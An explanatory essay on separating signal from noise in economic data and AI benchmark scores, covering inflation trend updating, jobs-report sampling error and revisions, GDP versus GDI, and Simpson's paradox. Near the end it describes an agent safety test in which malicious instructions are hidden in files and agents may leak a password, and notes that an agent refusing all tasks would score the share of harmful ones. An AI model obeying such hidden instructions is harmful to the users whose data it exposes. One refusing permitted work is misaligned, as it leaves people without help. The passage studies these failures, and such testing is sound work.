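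Later readings also improve the estimate for earlier months, because they show whether a jump lasted. With q at 0.1 and noise of 0.3 point, the typical error in a month's estimate falls from 0.16 point at the time to 0.12 once many later readings are in. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) describes a neural network that calculates each month's trend only from data up to that month, so past estimates change only when economists re-estimate the network. This makes the history steadier, but it doesn't make the first estimate more accurate, because later data still contain information about the earlier month.

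### When the rule goes wrong

The formula gives the best K only if the analyst has the right variances, and nobody observes those directly. Suppose the economists think a reading has noise of 0.3 when the true figure is 0.9. They use K = 0.5 instead of 0.1, and their typical error rises from 0.30 to 0.47, so they would have done better to ignore the reading. The opposite mistake does less harm. If the true noise is 0.3 and they assume 0.9, their typical error still falls from 0.30 to 0.27, although the correct K would have lowered it to 0.21.

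The gap between two gauges helps indicate whether the assumed noise is realistic. Two gauges with independent errors of 0.3 should typically differ by about 0.42 point, and by less if their errors overlap. In September 2026, core inflation and the trimmed mean differed by 0.8 point. A single gap of that size could be chance, but one that persists for months suggests that at least one gauge is biased. The updating rule can't correct a bias because it assumes that errors average to zero.

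The size of the noise can change over time. Shephard found that q, the ratio of trend variance to noise variance, had moved by roughly two orders of magnitude for US inflation. An increase in q from 0.01 to 1 would raise K, the weight on a new reading, from 0.10 to 0.62. At the start of the 1980s the best estimate of the trend was close to the latest quarter's inflation. By 2012 a single quarter deserved very little weight, so an economist who still reacted to inflation data as in 1980 would have overreacted badly.

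The Cleveland Fed's *Simple Ways to Forecast Inflation* reports that four-quarter CPI inflation reached 5.3% in the third quarter of 2008 and was below zero two quarters later. When Shephard ran a model with fixed variances through this period, it overreacted to the fall in prices and then made very large forecast errors. A version that allowed the variances to change did better.

Extreme one-off shocks can move the estimate too far even when the assumed size of the usual noise is right. With a fixed K, a surprise three times as large moves the estimate three times as far. This is correct if the noise follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, but many economic shocks have fat tails, meaning that extremes are much more common.

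When noise has fat tails, a larger surprise can justify a smaller change in the estimate. Suppose core inflation has noise of 0.3 in 95% of months, but in the other 5% a strike or a recording error raises the noise to 3. A reading of 3.2% is probably from a normal month, so the estimate should rise from 2.5% to 2.84%, close to the 2.85% that a fixed K of 0.5 would give. A reading of 4.5% would be nearly impossible in a normal month, so it almost certainly comes from a bad one. The estimate should then rise only to 2.52%, whereas the fixed K would raise it to 3.5%.

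*State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* (2025) points out that a model whose noise can change size may treat one huge outlier as a lasting rise in volatility. As a remedy, the paper describes an adjustment that can enlarge the noise for a single period without changing it in later periods.

Discounting extreme readings is dangerous when the trend has really changed. If underlying inflation jumps from 2% to 4% and stays there, an estimate with K = 0.27 covers 27% of the distance after one reading, 72% after four and 90% only after seven or eight, which takes almost two years with quarterly data. An analyst who also treats the first high readings as outliers will take even longer. At the first reading, a one-off shock and a permanent change look identical, so the analyst has to wait for the next reading or find evidence outside the price data.

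A run of surprises in the same direction suggests that K is too low. If the model is right, each surprise is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever came before, so the chance that six in a row have the same sign is 1 in 32. If the trend climbs by 0.1 point every month, for example, an estimate with K = 0.27 settles into a permanent lag, and readings average about 0.37 point above it.

Shephard describes a method that Trigg and Leach proposed in 1967 for adjusting K automatically. They set K equal to the size of the average recent surprise, with positives and negatives offsetting each other, divided by the average size of recent surprises regardless of sign. K is near 0 when the surprises alternate in sign and approaches 1 when they all point the same way. If the surprises have been cancelling out and six of equal size then arrive in one direction, K climbs to 0.74 under the usual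 setting, which gives each new surprise a weight of 0.2 in both averages.

Raising K, the weight on each new reading, after a run of forecast errors with the same sign helps if there has been a real break, but runs also happen by chance. Even if the model is perfect, the probability of at least one run of six in five years of monthly readings is about 60%. An analyst who raises K after every run will therefore sometimes respond to noise. A run is better evidence of a break when it coincides with another sign of change, such as faster wage growth.

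### Whether to read the monthly report at all

If one month's headline inflation deserves a weight of only 0.1, is it worth looking at? The Atlanta Fed's *Should we even read the monthly inflation report* (2011) addresses this question. Studies that predict inflation from two- or three-year averages seem to imply that the latest month hardly matters, but the paper argues that they can't show the newest data contain no information, because they assume it from the start. The paper instead predicts the next three years of headline inflation from recent data alone, even a single month's report, and finds core inflation most useful over these short spans. That makes sense, because temporary swings in food and energy prices haven't had time to cancel out.

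The Federal Reserve Board study doesn't settle the matter either, although it expresses doubt that one-month, three-month and perhaps even six-month rates contain much information. An 18-month average easily beats a one-month rate used alone (K = 1). But the average still gives the latest month a weight of 1/18, or about 6%, so the evidence against relying on one month alone doesn't show that the latest month should get no weight.

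In the headline example, ignoring a single reading barely increases the typical error, which is 0.30 without the reading and 0.285 with it. Ignoring every reading increases the error much more. If the trend stays constant and the errors are independent, nine headline readings with noise of 0.9 are as informative as one core reading with noise of 0.3. Nine readings that average 3.5% should move the estimate from 2.5% to 3.0%, but an official who dismissed each one as too noisy would still be at 2.5%. Waller's experience in 2021, when he looked past one shock after another, shows how easily this can happen.

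It is right to ignore a reading completely when it adds only noise to what the analyst already has, as with a headline figure that equals core plus unrelated noise. Ignoring a reading can also be sensible for someone prone to overreact. By the formula for V, using a reading reduces the error as long as K is less than twice its best value. For the headline figure the best value is 0.1, so the limit is 0.2. Suppose an official's estimate is 2.5% and the headline is 3.5%. The official should read the report if they would respond by raising the estimate to 2.65%, but would be better off not seeing it if they would raise the estimate to 2.8%.

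## Sampling error, revisions and repeated runs

To apply the updating rule, analysts need the size of the noise in a reading, which they often have to guess. For US employment they can look up part of it, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes margins of error for its monthly figures. On December 4, 2026, the bureau reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November and that unemployment had fallen from 4.1% to 4.0%. Economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

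### Two surveys of American jobs

The two November figures come from different surveys (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). In the employer survey, businesses and government agencies report how many people are on their payrolls. In the household survey, people report whether they worked or looked for work.

| | Employer survey | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Jobs | People aged 16 and over |
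| Monthly sample | About 119,000 businesses and agencies, with 622,000 worksites | About 60,000 households |
| Farm workers and unincorporated self-employed | Left out | Included |
| Smallest significant monthly change in employment | About 122,000 | About 650,000 |
| Best-known figure | Payroll growth | Unemployment rate |

A nurse who works at two hospitals counts as two jobs in the payroll survey and one employed person in the household survey. If a self-employed carpenter joins a building firm, payroll employment rises by one and household employment doesn't change. The two surveys would therefore disagree at times even if they covered every employer and every household.

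The 122,000 is a 90% margin of error. If the bureau repeated the survey with many different samples, about 90% of the estimates would fall within 122,000 of the true change. The typical size of the sampling error, called the standard error, is therefore about 74,000 jobs.

For November, the margin gives a range from a loss of 128,000 jobs to a gain of 116,000. Based on this reading alone, the chance that employment actually fell was about 53%. The range includes the gain of 90,000 that economists expected, but not the 166,000 jobs a month that the economy added on average in 2023 and 2024. One month's data is therefore enough to conclude that hiring was slower than in those years, but not that employers cut jobs.

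Some of the surprise at these reports comes from sampling error. Economists' forecasts missed by an average of about 88,000 jobs in 2026, up from about 50,000 in the 2010s, according to Mint's *US jobs report* (2026). The standard error is 74,000, so even a forecaster who knew the true change every month would miss the published figure by 59,000 on average.

The drop in unemployment is no more certain than the drop in payrolls. The unemployment rate fell by only 0.1 percentage point in November, and the bureau's margin of error for a monthly change is about 0.3 point when unemployment is around 6% and somewhat less at 4%. The Los Angeles Times attributed the lower rate to people leaving the labor force, which consists of everyone who has a job or is looking for one. That explanation is consistent with the survey's estimates, in which the labor force shrank by 178,000 and employment rose by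 22,000, leaving 200,000 fewer unemployed people. But the margin of error for the number of unemployed is about 425,000, and 178,000 is a tiny change in a labor force of 170 million, so the survey doesn't establish that any of the three numbers moved.

The unemployment rate has stayed between 4.0% and 4.3% every month since March, which establishes that unemployment is low. This is compatible with flat payrolls. Some economists think the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because more people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving.

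The surveys can also diverge for months. Richter (2026), in *Today’s Chaotic Jobs Data Is Exactly Why my Bold Red Lines*, calculated that household employment had risen by nearly 1.5 million in four months. Payrolls rose by 327,000 in that time. If the household survey's margin of error grows with time as the employer survey's does, it is about 1 million over four months. Sampling error could then account for most, though perhaps not all, of the 1.1 million gap.

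### What averaging can't remove

Averaging several months shrinks the sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published margins of error for payroll changes over four time spans ending in September 2026. The figures below are those margins divided by the number of months in each span.

| Months averaged | Average monthly change | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | 122,000 |
| 3 | 51,000 | 56,000 |
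| 6 | 66,000 | 36,000 |
| 12 | 41,000 | 23,000 |

Only the six-month and twelve-month averages are clearly above zero. The economist Jared Bernstein, in *A Surprisingly Weak November Jobs Report Follows A Surprisingly Strong One*, advised readers to look for the trend and not give the November report much weight. If they needed a number, he suggested the three-month average of 47,000. Richter uses six months for very volatile data, which gives 58,000. With September's margins, the three-month range is −9,000 to 103,000 and the six-month range is 22,000 to 94,000, so the longer average supports the claim that employment was still growing and the shorter one doesn't quite. (The updating rule leads to a similar number: with K at 0.3, November lowers an estimate of 67,000 to 45,000.)

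These margins cover only sampling error. Many employers answer late, and the bureau revises each month's figure twice as their answers arrive. In 2024, the response rate rose from about 60% at the first release to about 90% at the third, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the GAO, the US government's audit office. The bureau first estimated payroll growth for September 2026 at 29,000, then revised it to 60,000 and later to 3,000.

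Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, found that revisions between the first and third releases averaged 0.065% of private employment in 2020–2025, or about 88,000 jobs, up from 0.028% in 2015–2019. The San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions*, however, concluded that recent large revisions resemble other large revisions of the last 60 years. The two findings are compatible because revisions were unusually small in the late 2010s, and Decker's average for 2007–2009 was also 0.065%.

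A larger correction comes every February, when the bureau matches its count for the previous March to unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs, and spreads the difference over the preceding months. Over the past ten years this benchmark revision has averaged 0.2% of employment in either direction. On 159 million jobs that is about 320,000, or 26,000 a month for a year. Because the revision shifts every month in the same direction, averaging more months doesn't reduce it. The February 2026 revision cut average job growth in 2025 from about 50,000 a month to 15,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025*. That 35,000 cut exceeds the sampling margin on a twelve-month average.

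The bureau's preliminary estimate of the next benchmark revision is a reduction of only 79,000 jobs over the year to March 2026, or less than 7,000 a month. The bureau has not yet made such an estimate for the months since March, including the six in the average of 58,000.

The unemployment rate has no benchmark revision, but Decker warns that this doesn't make it the more reliable number. No fuller count of the unemployed exists for the bureau to correct the rate against, so any bias stays in the data.

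### News and noise in revisions

How far a revision should shake trust in first releases depends on what kind of revision it is. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro drew the distinction in *News or Noise* (1986). Let F be the first release and L the later, fuller figure. In the first case,

L = F + news

where the news is unrelated to F. The statisticians made the best possible use of the data they had, and the revision reflects information that arrived afterwards. In the other case,

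F = L + noise

where the noise is unrelated to L. The first release contained an error, such as an unrepresentative sample, and the revision takes it out.

Suppose the later figures for a country's growth have a standard deviation of 2 points and the revisions have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The first releases vary less than the later figures if the revisions are news, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and more if they are noise, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If a first release is 3 points above average, the best forecast of the later figure is also 3 points above average under news, but only 2.1 points above under noise, because part of the gap is probably error.

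The revisions are equally large in both cases, so an analyst can't tell them apart by size and has to check whether the first release predicts the revision. If unusually high first releases tend to be revised down, they contain noise and the analyst should discount them. If nothing known at the time predicts the revision, the first release is the best available forecast of the final figure, though it may still be far from it.

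Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to estimates of US gross national product, then the main measure of output, were mostly news. Two years earlier, they and David Runkle had found that revisions to estimates of the money supply were mostly noise.

Payroll revisions are partly predictable, so they aren't purely news. Decker shows that they have been persistently negative in recent years. Pinheiro and Quinlan found in *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) that past benchmark revisions may help predict later ones. Their earlier working paper, *BLS Payroll Revisions*, also found some evidence that monthly revisions near the start or end of a recession tend to go in the same direction as the economy and to be followed by others in that direction. First releases would then understate both slumps and recoveries. But large revisions also occurred at many other times, so a run of downward revisions,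 like those that took 78,000 jobs off the September and October 2026 figures, is weak evidence of a recession.

A first release can be a poor guide to underlying change even if its revisions are pure news. For example, the first release for November may be the best forecast of November's final figure, but that final figure can still reflect a strike or bad weather that has no bearing on the following months.

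### Output measured twice

Economists have a different way to see the noise in estimates of national output, because they can measure output as either spending or income. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending on final goods and services. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up what people, businesses and the government receive from producing them. If a customer pays $5 for a coffee, the same $5 goes to the café's staff, its owner, its suppliers and the tax office. Total spending and total income in the whole economy are therefore equal by definition.

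The published figures differ because the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates spending largely from surveys of businesses, and wages and profits largely from payroll and tax records. Some of these data take years to become final. Decker reports that, as of February 2026, the monthly surveys of retailers and manufacturers used to estimate GDP had been matched to fuller annual data only through 2022. He found that annual revisions to the level of GDP have averaged 0.7% since 2004, more than twice the 0.3% for private payrolls.

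The gap between GDP and GDI shows how much error the two contain together, but not how to divide it. If their errors are unrelated, then

variance of the gap = variance of GDP's error + variance of GDI's error

and a typical gap of 2 points is compatible with either measure being perfect. Economists need outside evidence to decide between them.

Jeremy Nalewaik, then a Federal Reserve economist, collected such evidence in *The Income- and Expenditure-Side Estimates of U.S. Output Growth* (2010). Over the previous 25 years, GDI had swung more than GDP between booms and recessions. He found that GDP estimates tended to move toward GDI when statisticians revised them, and that GDI was more closely related to other business-cycle indicators. He concluded that GDI was the better guide to the cycle and that the 2007–09 recession was probably somewhat worse than GDP showed.

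The more variable measure can be the better one. If the errors are noise, the steadier measure is probably more accurate. But the errors can also be news, meaning that a measure is steady because its sources miss part of what happens. Suppose true growth swings between 4% and −2%, and a measure picks up only half of each swing. It will move between 2.5% and −0.5%, and look less noisy than a measure that gets every year right.

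An analyst can combine GDP and GDI instead of choosing between them. If their errors are unrelated noise, the updating rule applies, with GDP as the old estimate and GDI as the reading. Suppose GDP growth is 3%, GDI growth is 1%, and their errors have standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 point. The weight on GDI is then 2.25 / (2.25 + 1) = 0.69, and the combined estimate is 1.6%. A simple average would be 2%.

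GDPplus, which the Philadelphia Fed publishes, combines GDP and GDI in a more elaborate way. Nalewaik, Borağan Aruoba, Francis Diebold and two other economists developed the method in *Improving GDP Measurement* (2016). They treat GDP and GDI as two noisy measurements of true growth, which can't be observed, and use a Kalman filter to estimate true growth. In one version they add the unemployment rate, which helps them estimate how the errors in GDP and GDI are related because its own errors come from a separate survey. Their estimates gave GDI more weight than GDP. They also found that true growth was more persistent than either published series suggests, so a weak quarter is more likely to be followed by another.

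GDI hasn't always been the better guide. In September 2024 the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDI growth for the second quarter from 1.3% to 3.4%, while its estimate of GDP growth stayed at 3.0%. Anyone relying on GDI that summer would have seen a slowdown that the revision erased. GDI also comes out at least a month after the first GDP estimate. Combining the two is therefore easier to justify than replacing GDP with GDI.

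### Error bars on AI benchmarks

A score on an AI benchmark has sampling error if its questions stand in for a larger set that someone could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that gets 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 8 points either way, so a model that gets 75% could still be better. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

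For a long time, developers reported scores without such calculations. Evan Miller of Anthropic set out the standard remedies in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), all of which start by relaxing the assumption that answers are independent of each other.

Questions often come in groups. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, tested the language models behind telephone agents on 490 simulated calls, ten for each of 49 agents. All ten calls share the same agent's instructions, which typically run to about 30,000 characters. A model that misreads them may fail several calls for one reason. If groups have m questions and results within a group have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of

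√(1 + (m − 1)r)

With m = 10 and r = 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.67, so 490 calls give an estimate about as precise as 175 independent ones would. If the test scored each call as pass or fail and a model passed 70%, its standard error would be 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 if the calls were independent. Miller found that allowing for groups could more than triple the standard error on some popular tests.

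Models also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so testers can run each question several times. This removes one source of error and leaves another. If pᵢ is the model's chance of getting question i right and the tester runs every question k times, the variance of the average score is

[variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k] / n

Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 60% chance on each of the other 50. Its expected score is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points after one run and 2.3 after ten. More runs can't bring the standard error below 2 points, because a different set of 100 questions might have been harder or easier. If the buyer cares only about these 100 questions, perhaps because they are the company's own tasks, the error from the choice of questions disappears, and enough runs can bring the standard error close to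 zero.

Comparing two models question by question is often the cheapest improvement. Suppose one scores 80% and the other 75% on the same 400 questions. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the 5-point difference a standard error of 2.9 points, which isn't enough to rule out chance. But if the first model was right on 40 questions that the second missed, and the second on 20 that the first missed, the two agreed on the other 340. Those say nothing about which model is better. The standard error of the paired difference is

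√(60/400 − 0.05²) / √400 = 0.019

or 1.9 points, and the lead is now 2.6 times its standard error. Pairing helps because both models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller put the correlation between leading models' results at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests, and in this example it is 0.58.

None of these formulas can detect a question set that favors one result. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model trained in rounds on problems it had proposed itself. The first round appeared to raise its score on the original exam. The researchers then wrote a new exam of 2,340 questions, chosen without regard to which ones the starting model could answer, and the first round's gain fell to 0.4 point (95% range −1.6 to 2.3). The trained model scored 37.1 points lower on the 8.3% of new questions that the starting model had answered correctly, and 3.8 points higher on the rest. Both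 changes are mostly regression to the mean, since luck accounted for some of the starting model's right and wrong answers. An exam of only the questions that the starting model had missed would have shown a 3.8-point gain with almost no real improvement. Later rounds did help, and by the third the score had doubled to 16.7%.

Familiar questions cause a similar bias. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law. Running the original questions a hundred times would have made the score precise, but it would still have overstated what the models understood by several points.

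Training itself adds noise, which matters to developers who use benchmarks to choose between training methods. *Signal and Noise* (2025), by Heineman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, defines a benchmark's signal as how widely it separates better models from worse ones, and its noise as how much a model's score fluctuates from step to step in training. A 5-point lead means little on a benchmark that spreads models over 30 points if scores fluctuate by 10, but it means a lot on one that spreads them over 10 points if scores fluctuate by only 1.

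"Signal and Noise" compared 30 benchmarks using 375 open-weight models and about 900,000 results. Experiments on small models more reliably predicted which design choice would be better for a large model when the benchmark had a higher ratio of signal to noise. Averaging scores from several points in training helped, as did measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. Dropping the noisiest subtasks from a suite also made its average more reliable. Core inflation similarly excludes volatile food and energy prices, and both measures can omit something important, since a noisy subtask may test an ability the buyer needs.

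### Right once or right every time

Sometimes a buyer wants to know how much a model's results vary between runs. Suppose a model answers 97% of 500 easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% of them correctly on five tries in a row.

Sampling error can't explain the 11-point drop from 97% to a consistent score of 86%, because the standard error at 97% on 500 questions is only about 0.8 point. The drop also shows that the model's mistakes are spread over far more than 3% of the questions, since it missed 14% of them at least once in five tries. If it always failed the same 3% and answered the rest correctly every time, its consistent score would still be 97%. If it had an independent 3% chance of failing on every try, it would get a question right five times in a row only 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time.

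The single-try score estimates how many mistakes to expect over many separate requests. A company that sends a model 1,000 different questions like these can expect about 30 wrong answers. The consistent score is better for someone who wants to automate one task and run it every day, because it estimates the chance that the model will handle that task reliably. Neither score directly measures how often a model will finish a long job. If the job has 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of success, the model will complete it without a mistake only 54% of the time.

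*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) sets a stricter standard. Its test is the hardest set of questions on which a model makes no mistakes, after people have corrected faulty questions and answers. The standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, but some doubt remains, because a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still get 100 independent questions right about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

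The failure rate also depends on how the questions were chosen. If the testers started from questions that a model had already answered wrongly, the rate will probably be higher than on easy tasks in general. If most of the wrong answers involve images, a buyer who sends a model only text should look at its results on the text questions alone.

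## Totals that move against their parts

A model that scores 58% overall can be better at every kind of task than one that scores 72%. Suppose model A solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while model B solves 80% and 40%. If 80% of A's tasks are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A scores 58% and B scores 72%.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 |
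| Model B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 |

B leads because of a mix effect, the part of a difference between two totals that comes from the groups making up different shares of each total. When a mix effect is large enough that one side leads in every group but the other leads in the total, statisticians call the result Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

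In this example, A scores 10 points higher than B on both kinds of task. But A's share of easy tasks is 60 percentage points lower than B's, and both models score 40 points higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the mix lowers A's total by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points relative to B's. A's total is therefore 24 − 10 = 14 points lower than B's. The total reverses the order whenever B's share of easy tasks is more than 25 percentage points higher than A's, because a 25-point difference in share lowers A's relative total by 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, which cancels its lead.

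Unlike sampling noise, a mix effect doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With 100 tasks each, B's lead is about 2.1 times its standard error, so a cautious reader might still attribute it to chance. With 10,000 tasks each in the same proportions, the expected scores are still 58% and 72%, but the lead is 21 times its standard error, so the extra data only make people more confident in the wrong model.

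The remedy is to use the same weights for both models. If easy and hard tasks each count for half, A scores 70% and B scores 60%.

### Average pay in spring 2020

Mix effects can also distort changes over time. In April 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the US economy, employers cut about 20.5 million jobs, yet average hourly pay in the private sector rose by $1.34, or 4.7%, to $30.01. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said the average rose largely because so many of the people who lost their jobs were low-paid. When some of them returned to work in June, the average fell by 35 cents.

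Average pay can rise while everyone's pay falls. Suppose 40 workers earn $15 an hour and 60 earn $35, for an average of $27. Half of the low-paid workers lose their jobs, and employers cut everyone else's pay by 5%. The average rises to $28.50.

To separate the two effects, let sᵢ be group i's share of the workers and rᵢ its pay. Then

change in average = Σ sᵢ(old) × [rᵢ(new) − rᵢ(old)] + Σ [sᵢ(new) − sᵢ(old)] × rᵢ(new)

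The first sum uses the old shares and measures the change within the groups, a fall of $1.35. The second is the mix effect, a rise of $2.85. Together they equal the $1.50 rise in the average. An analyst could instead use the new shares in the first sum and the old pay in the second, which gives a fall of $1.50 and a mix effect of $3.00. The choice between old and new weights makes little difference here. The Laspeyres and Paasche price indexes differ by the same choice.

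The bureau also publishes the Employment Cost Index, which uses fixed weights to track pay for a constant mix of industries and occupations. Its wage component rose just 0.4% between March and June 2020. April's jump in average pay was not a sign that employers were competing for workers, because they were cutting jobs at the time.

Fixed weights correct only for shifts between the groups the analyst has defined. If restaurants laid off their lowest-paid waiters first, average pay among waiters would rise even if no waiter got a raise. An index with a fixed weight for waiters would count that as higher pay.

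### Admissions at Berkeley

For the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied to its graduate programs and 35% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell investigated the gap in a 1975 article in *Science*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* cites as an example of why the paradox matters in tests for discrimination. These are the figures for the six largest departments:

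| Department | Men who applied | Share admitted | Women who applied | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate in four of the six departments and a slightly lower one in the other two, so this isn't a complete Simpson's paradox. But the 14-point gap in the overall rate comes from men and women applying to different departments. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants, while only 7% of the women did.

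The result here depends heavily on which fixed weights are used. If men had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as women, and each department had kept its admission rate for men, 30.2% of men would have got in, almost the same as the women's 30.4%. If women had applied in the same proportions as men, 51.6% of them would have got in, 7 points more than the men. Most of the difference between the two comparisons comes from department A, which admitted a much higher share of its female applicants than of its male ones. It received 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. The women's deficit disappears in both comparisons, but reporting only one could make the university look either neutral or strongly favorable to women.

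Of the 85 departments where Bickel and his colleagues could compare the sexes, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six significantly fewer men. This is good evidence that admissions committees weren't generally favoring men, provided the men and women who applied to each department were about equally qualified. But it doesn't show that women had the same chances. The three researchers thought upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded fields with fewer places, and the departmental figures don't measure that effect.

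### When to trust the total

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that no amount of data can settle whether the total or the parts are right, because the answer depends on what causes the grouping. He uses these recovery rates for patients who did or didn't take a drug:

| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
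| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Suppose group 1 is men and group 2 is women. Men recover more often whether or not they take the drug, and in this sample they were also more likely to take it, so the drug looks good in the total. The separate figures for men and women are the ones to trust, and nobody should take the drug. A doctor who trusted both the total and the separate figures would have to withhold the drug from every patient whose sex was known and give it to anyone whose sex was unknown, which is absurd.

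Now suppose the numbers are the same, but the groups are patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment. Of the 40 patients who took the drug, 30 ended up with low blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 who didn't. If the drug caused that difference, the total is right and patients should take it. At any given blood pressure, the drug lowers the recovery rate by 10 points, perhaps through a side effect. But it also moves half of the patients from the high-pressure group to the low-pressure group, where the recovery rate is 40 points higher, and this adds 20 points. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would miss the drug's main benefit.

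The mix effect is 20 points in both cases. When patients are split by sex, it comes from who happened to take the drug, but when they are split by blood pressure, it comes from how the drug works.

Pearl proved that an action that helps every group must also help the whole population, as long as it doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. In the first case, the drug doesn't change patients' sex, so the total must be misleading. In the second case, the drug does change the groups' relative sizes, so the proof doesn't apply.

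Pearl shows that splitting data by a grouping that existed before the treatment can still mislead. Suppose rich patients are more likely to take a drug that does nothing, sick patients are less likely to recover, and a certain clinic attracts people who are either rich or sick. Among the clinic's patients, those who aren't rich are all sick, so the people who took the drug, who are more often rich, recover more often. Splitting the data by clinic makes a useless drug look effective, even though the patients chose the clinic before they took the drug. In the total, wealth and sickness are unrelated, so the drug correctly appears to do nothing.

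For a single grouping, Pearl's rule is to trust the parts if the treatment doesn't affect the grouping and if comparing people within each group removes every misleading link between treatment and outcome. Sometimes neither the total nor the parts are right. If rich patients take the drug more often and also recover more often for other reasons, separating men from women won't correct for wealth.

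Dividing the data more finely does not always help. In one of Pearl's examples, students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again when the students are grouped by both age and parents' income. Each new split can reverse the last result, so the analyst needs a reason to stop at a particular one.

At Berkeley, applicants' sex may have influenced which department they applied to. That makes department more like a patient's blood pressure, which a treatment can change, than the patient's sex, which it can't. The total is therefore the better guide to how being a woman affected an applicant's chance of admission, including through her choice of department. The departmental figures are better for judging how the admissions committees treated men and women.

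Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson’s Paradox Beyond Confounding* that Pearl's framework doesn't cover every case, because some reversals can't be explained by confounding, where an outside cause makes a treatment and an outcome move together. The 2020 pay figures may be an example, since a change in average pay is a fact about the workforce, not an estimate of a treatment's effect. An analyst still has to know why the mix of workers changed before deciding which figure to use.

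### Tests and jobs given to AI agents

An average can hide a difference between groups even when both sides of the comparison have the same mix of groups. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes tested two models as agents, meaning the models could use software tools to carry out tasks. The test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. English looked slightly safer overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but only model A showed this difference.

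Each model had 156 tasks in each language, so English didn't benefit from an easier mix. Across all languages, model A passed about 46% of tasks and model B about 23%, for an average of roughly 35%. If model B also passed 23% in English, model A must have passed about 57% for the English average to be 40%. The 5-point English advantage in the total would then be 11 points for model A and zero for model B, so the total would be a poor guide for a company that uses model B.

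Fraud and leaks of sensitive information both had pass rates of about 35%, and here the mix of tasks does matter. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, and others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The leakage tests also included harmless requests that were vague or risky, such as posting a set of messages when one contains a password. An agent passes a harmful task by refusing it but fails a harmless one if it refuses, so an agent that refused everything would have a pass rate equal to the share of harmful tasks. Fixed weights can't fully repair the comparison, because the fraud tests have no vague or risky requests to reweight.

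The mix of tasks is harder to control when people choose the tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the jobs its researchers give them. Unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on jobs of four to eight hours. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

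With differences that large, a change in what researchers delegate could by itself raise the total. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs, and there are no other kinds. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the jobs, overall success rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents haven't improved at either kind.

There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help grew notably between January and August. Agents are good at both, and their success rate for answering technical questions was 72%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The September report also found that researchers were delegating more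 long and high-level jobs, which would tend to lower the total.

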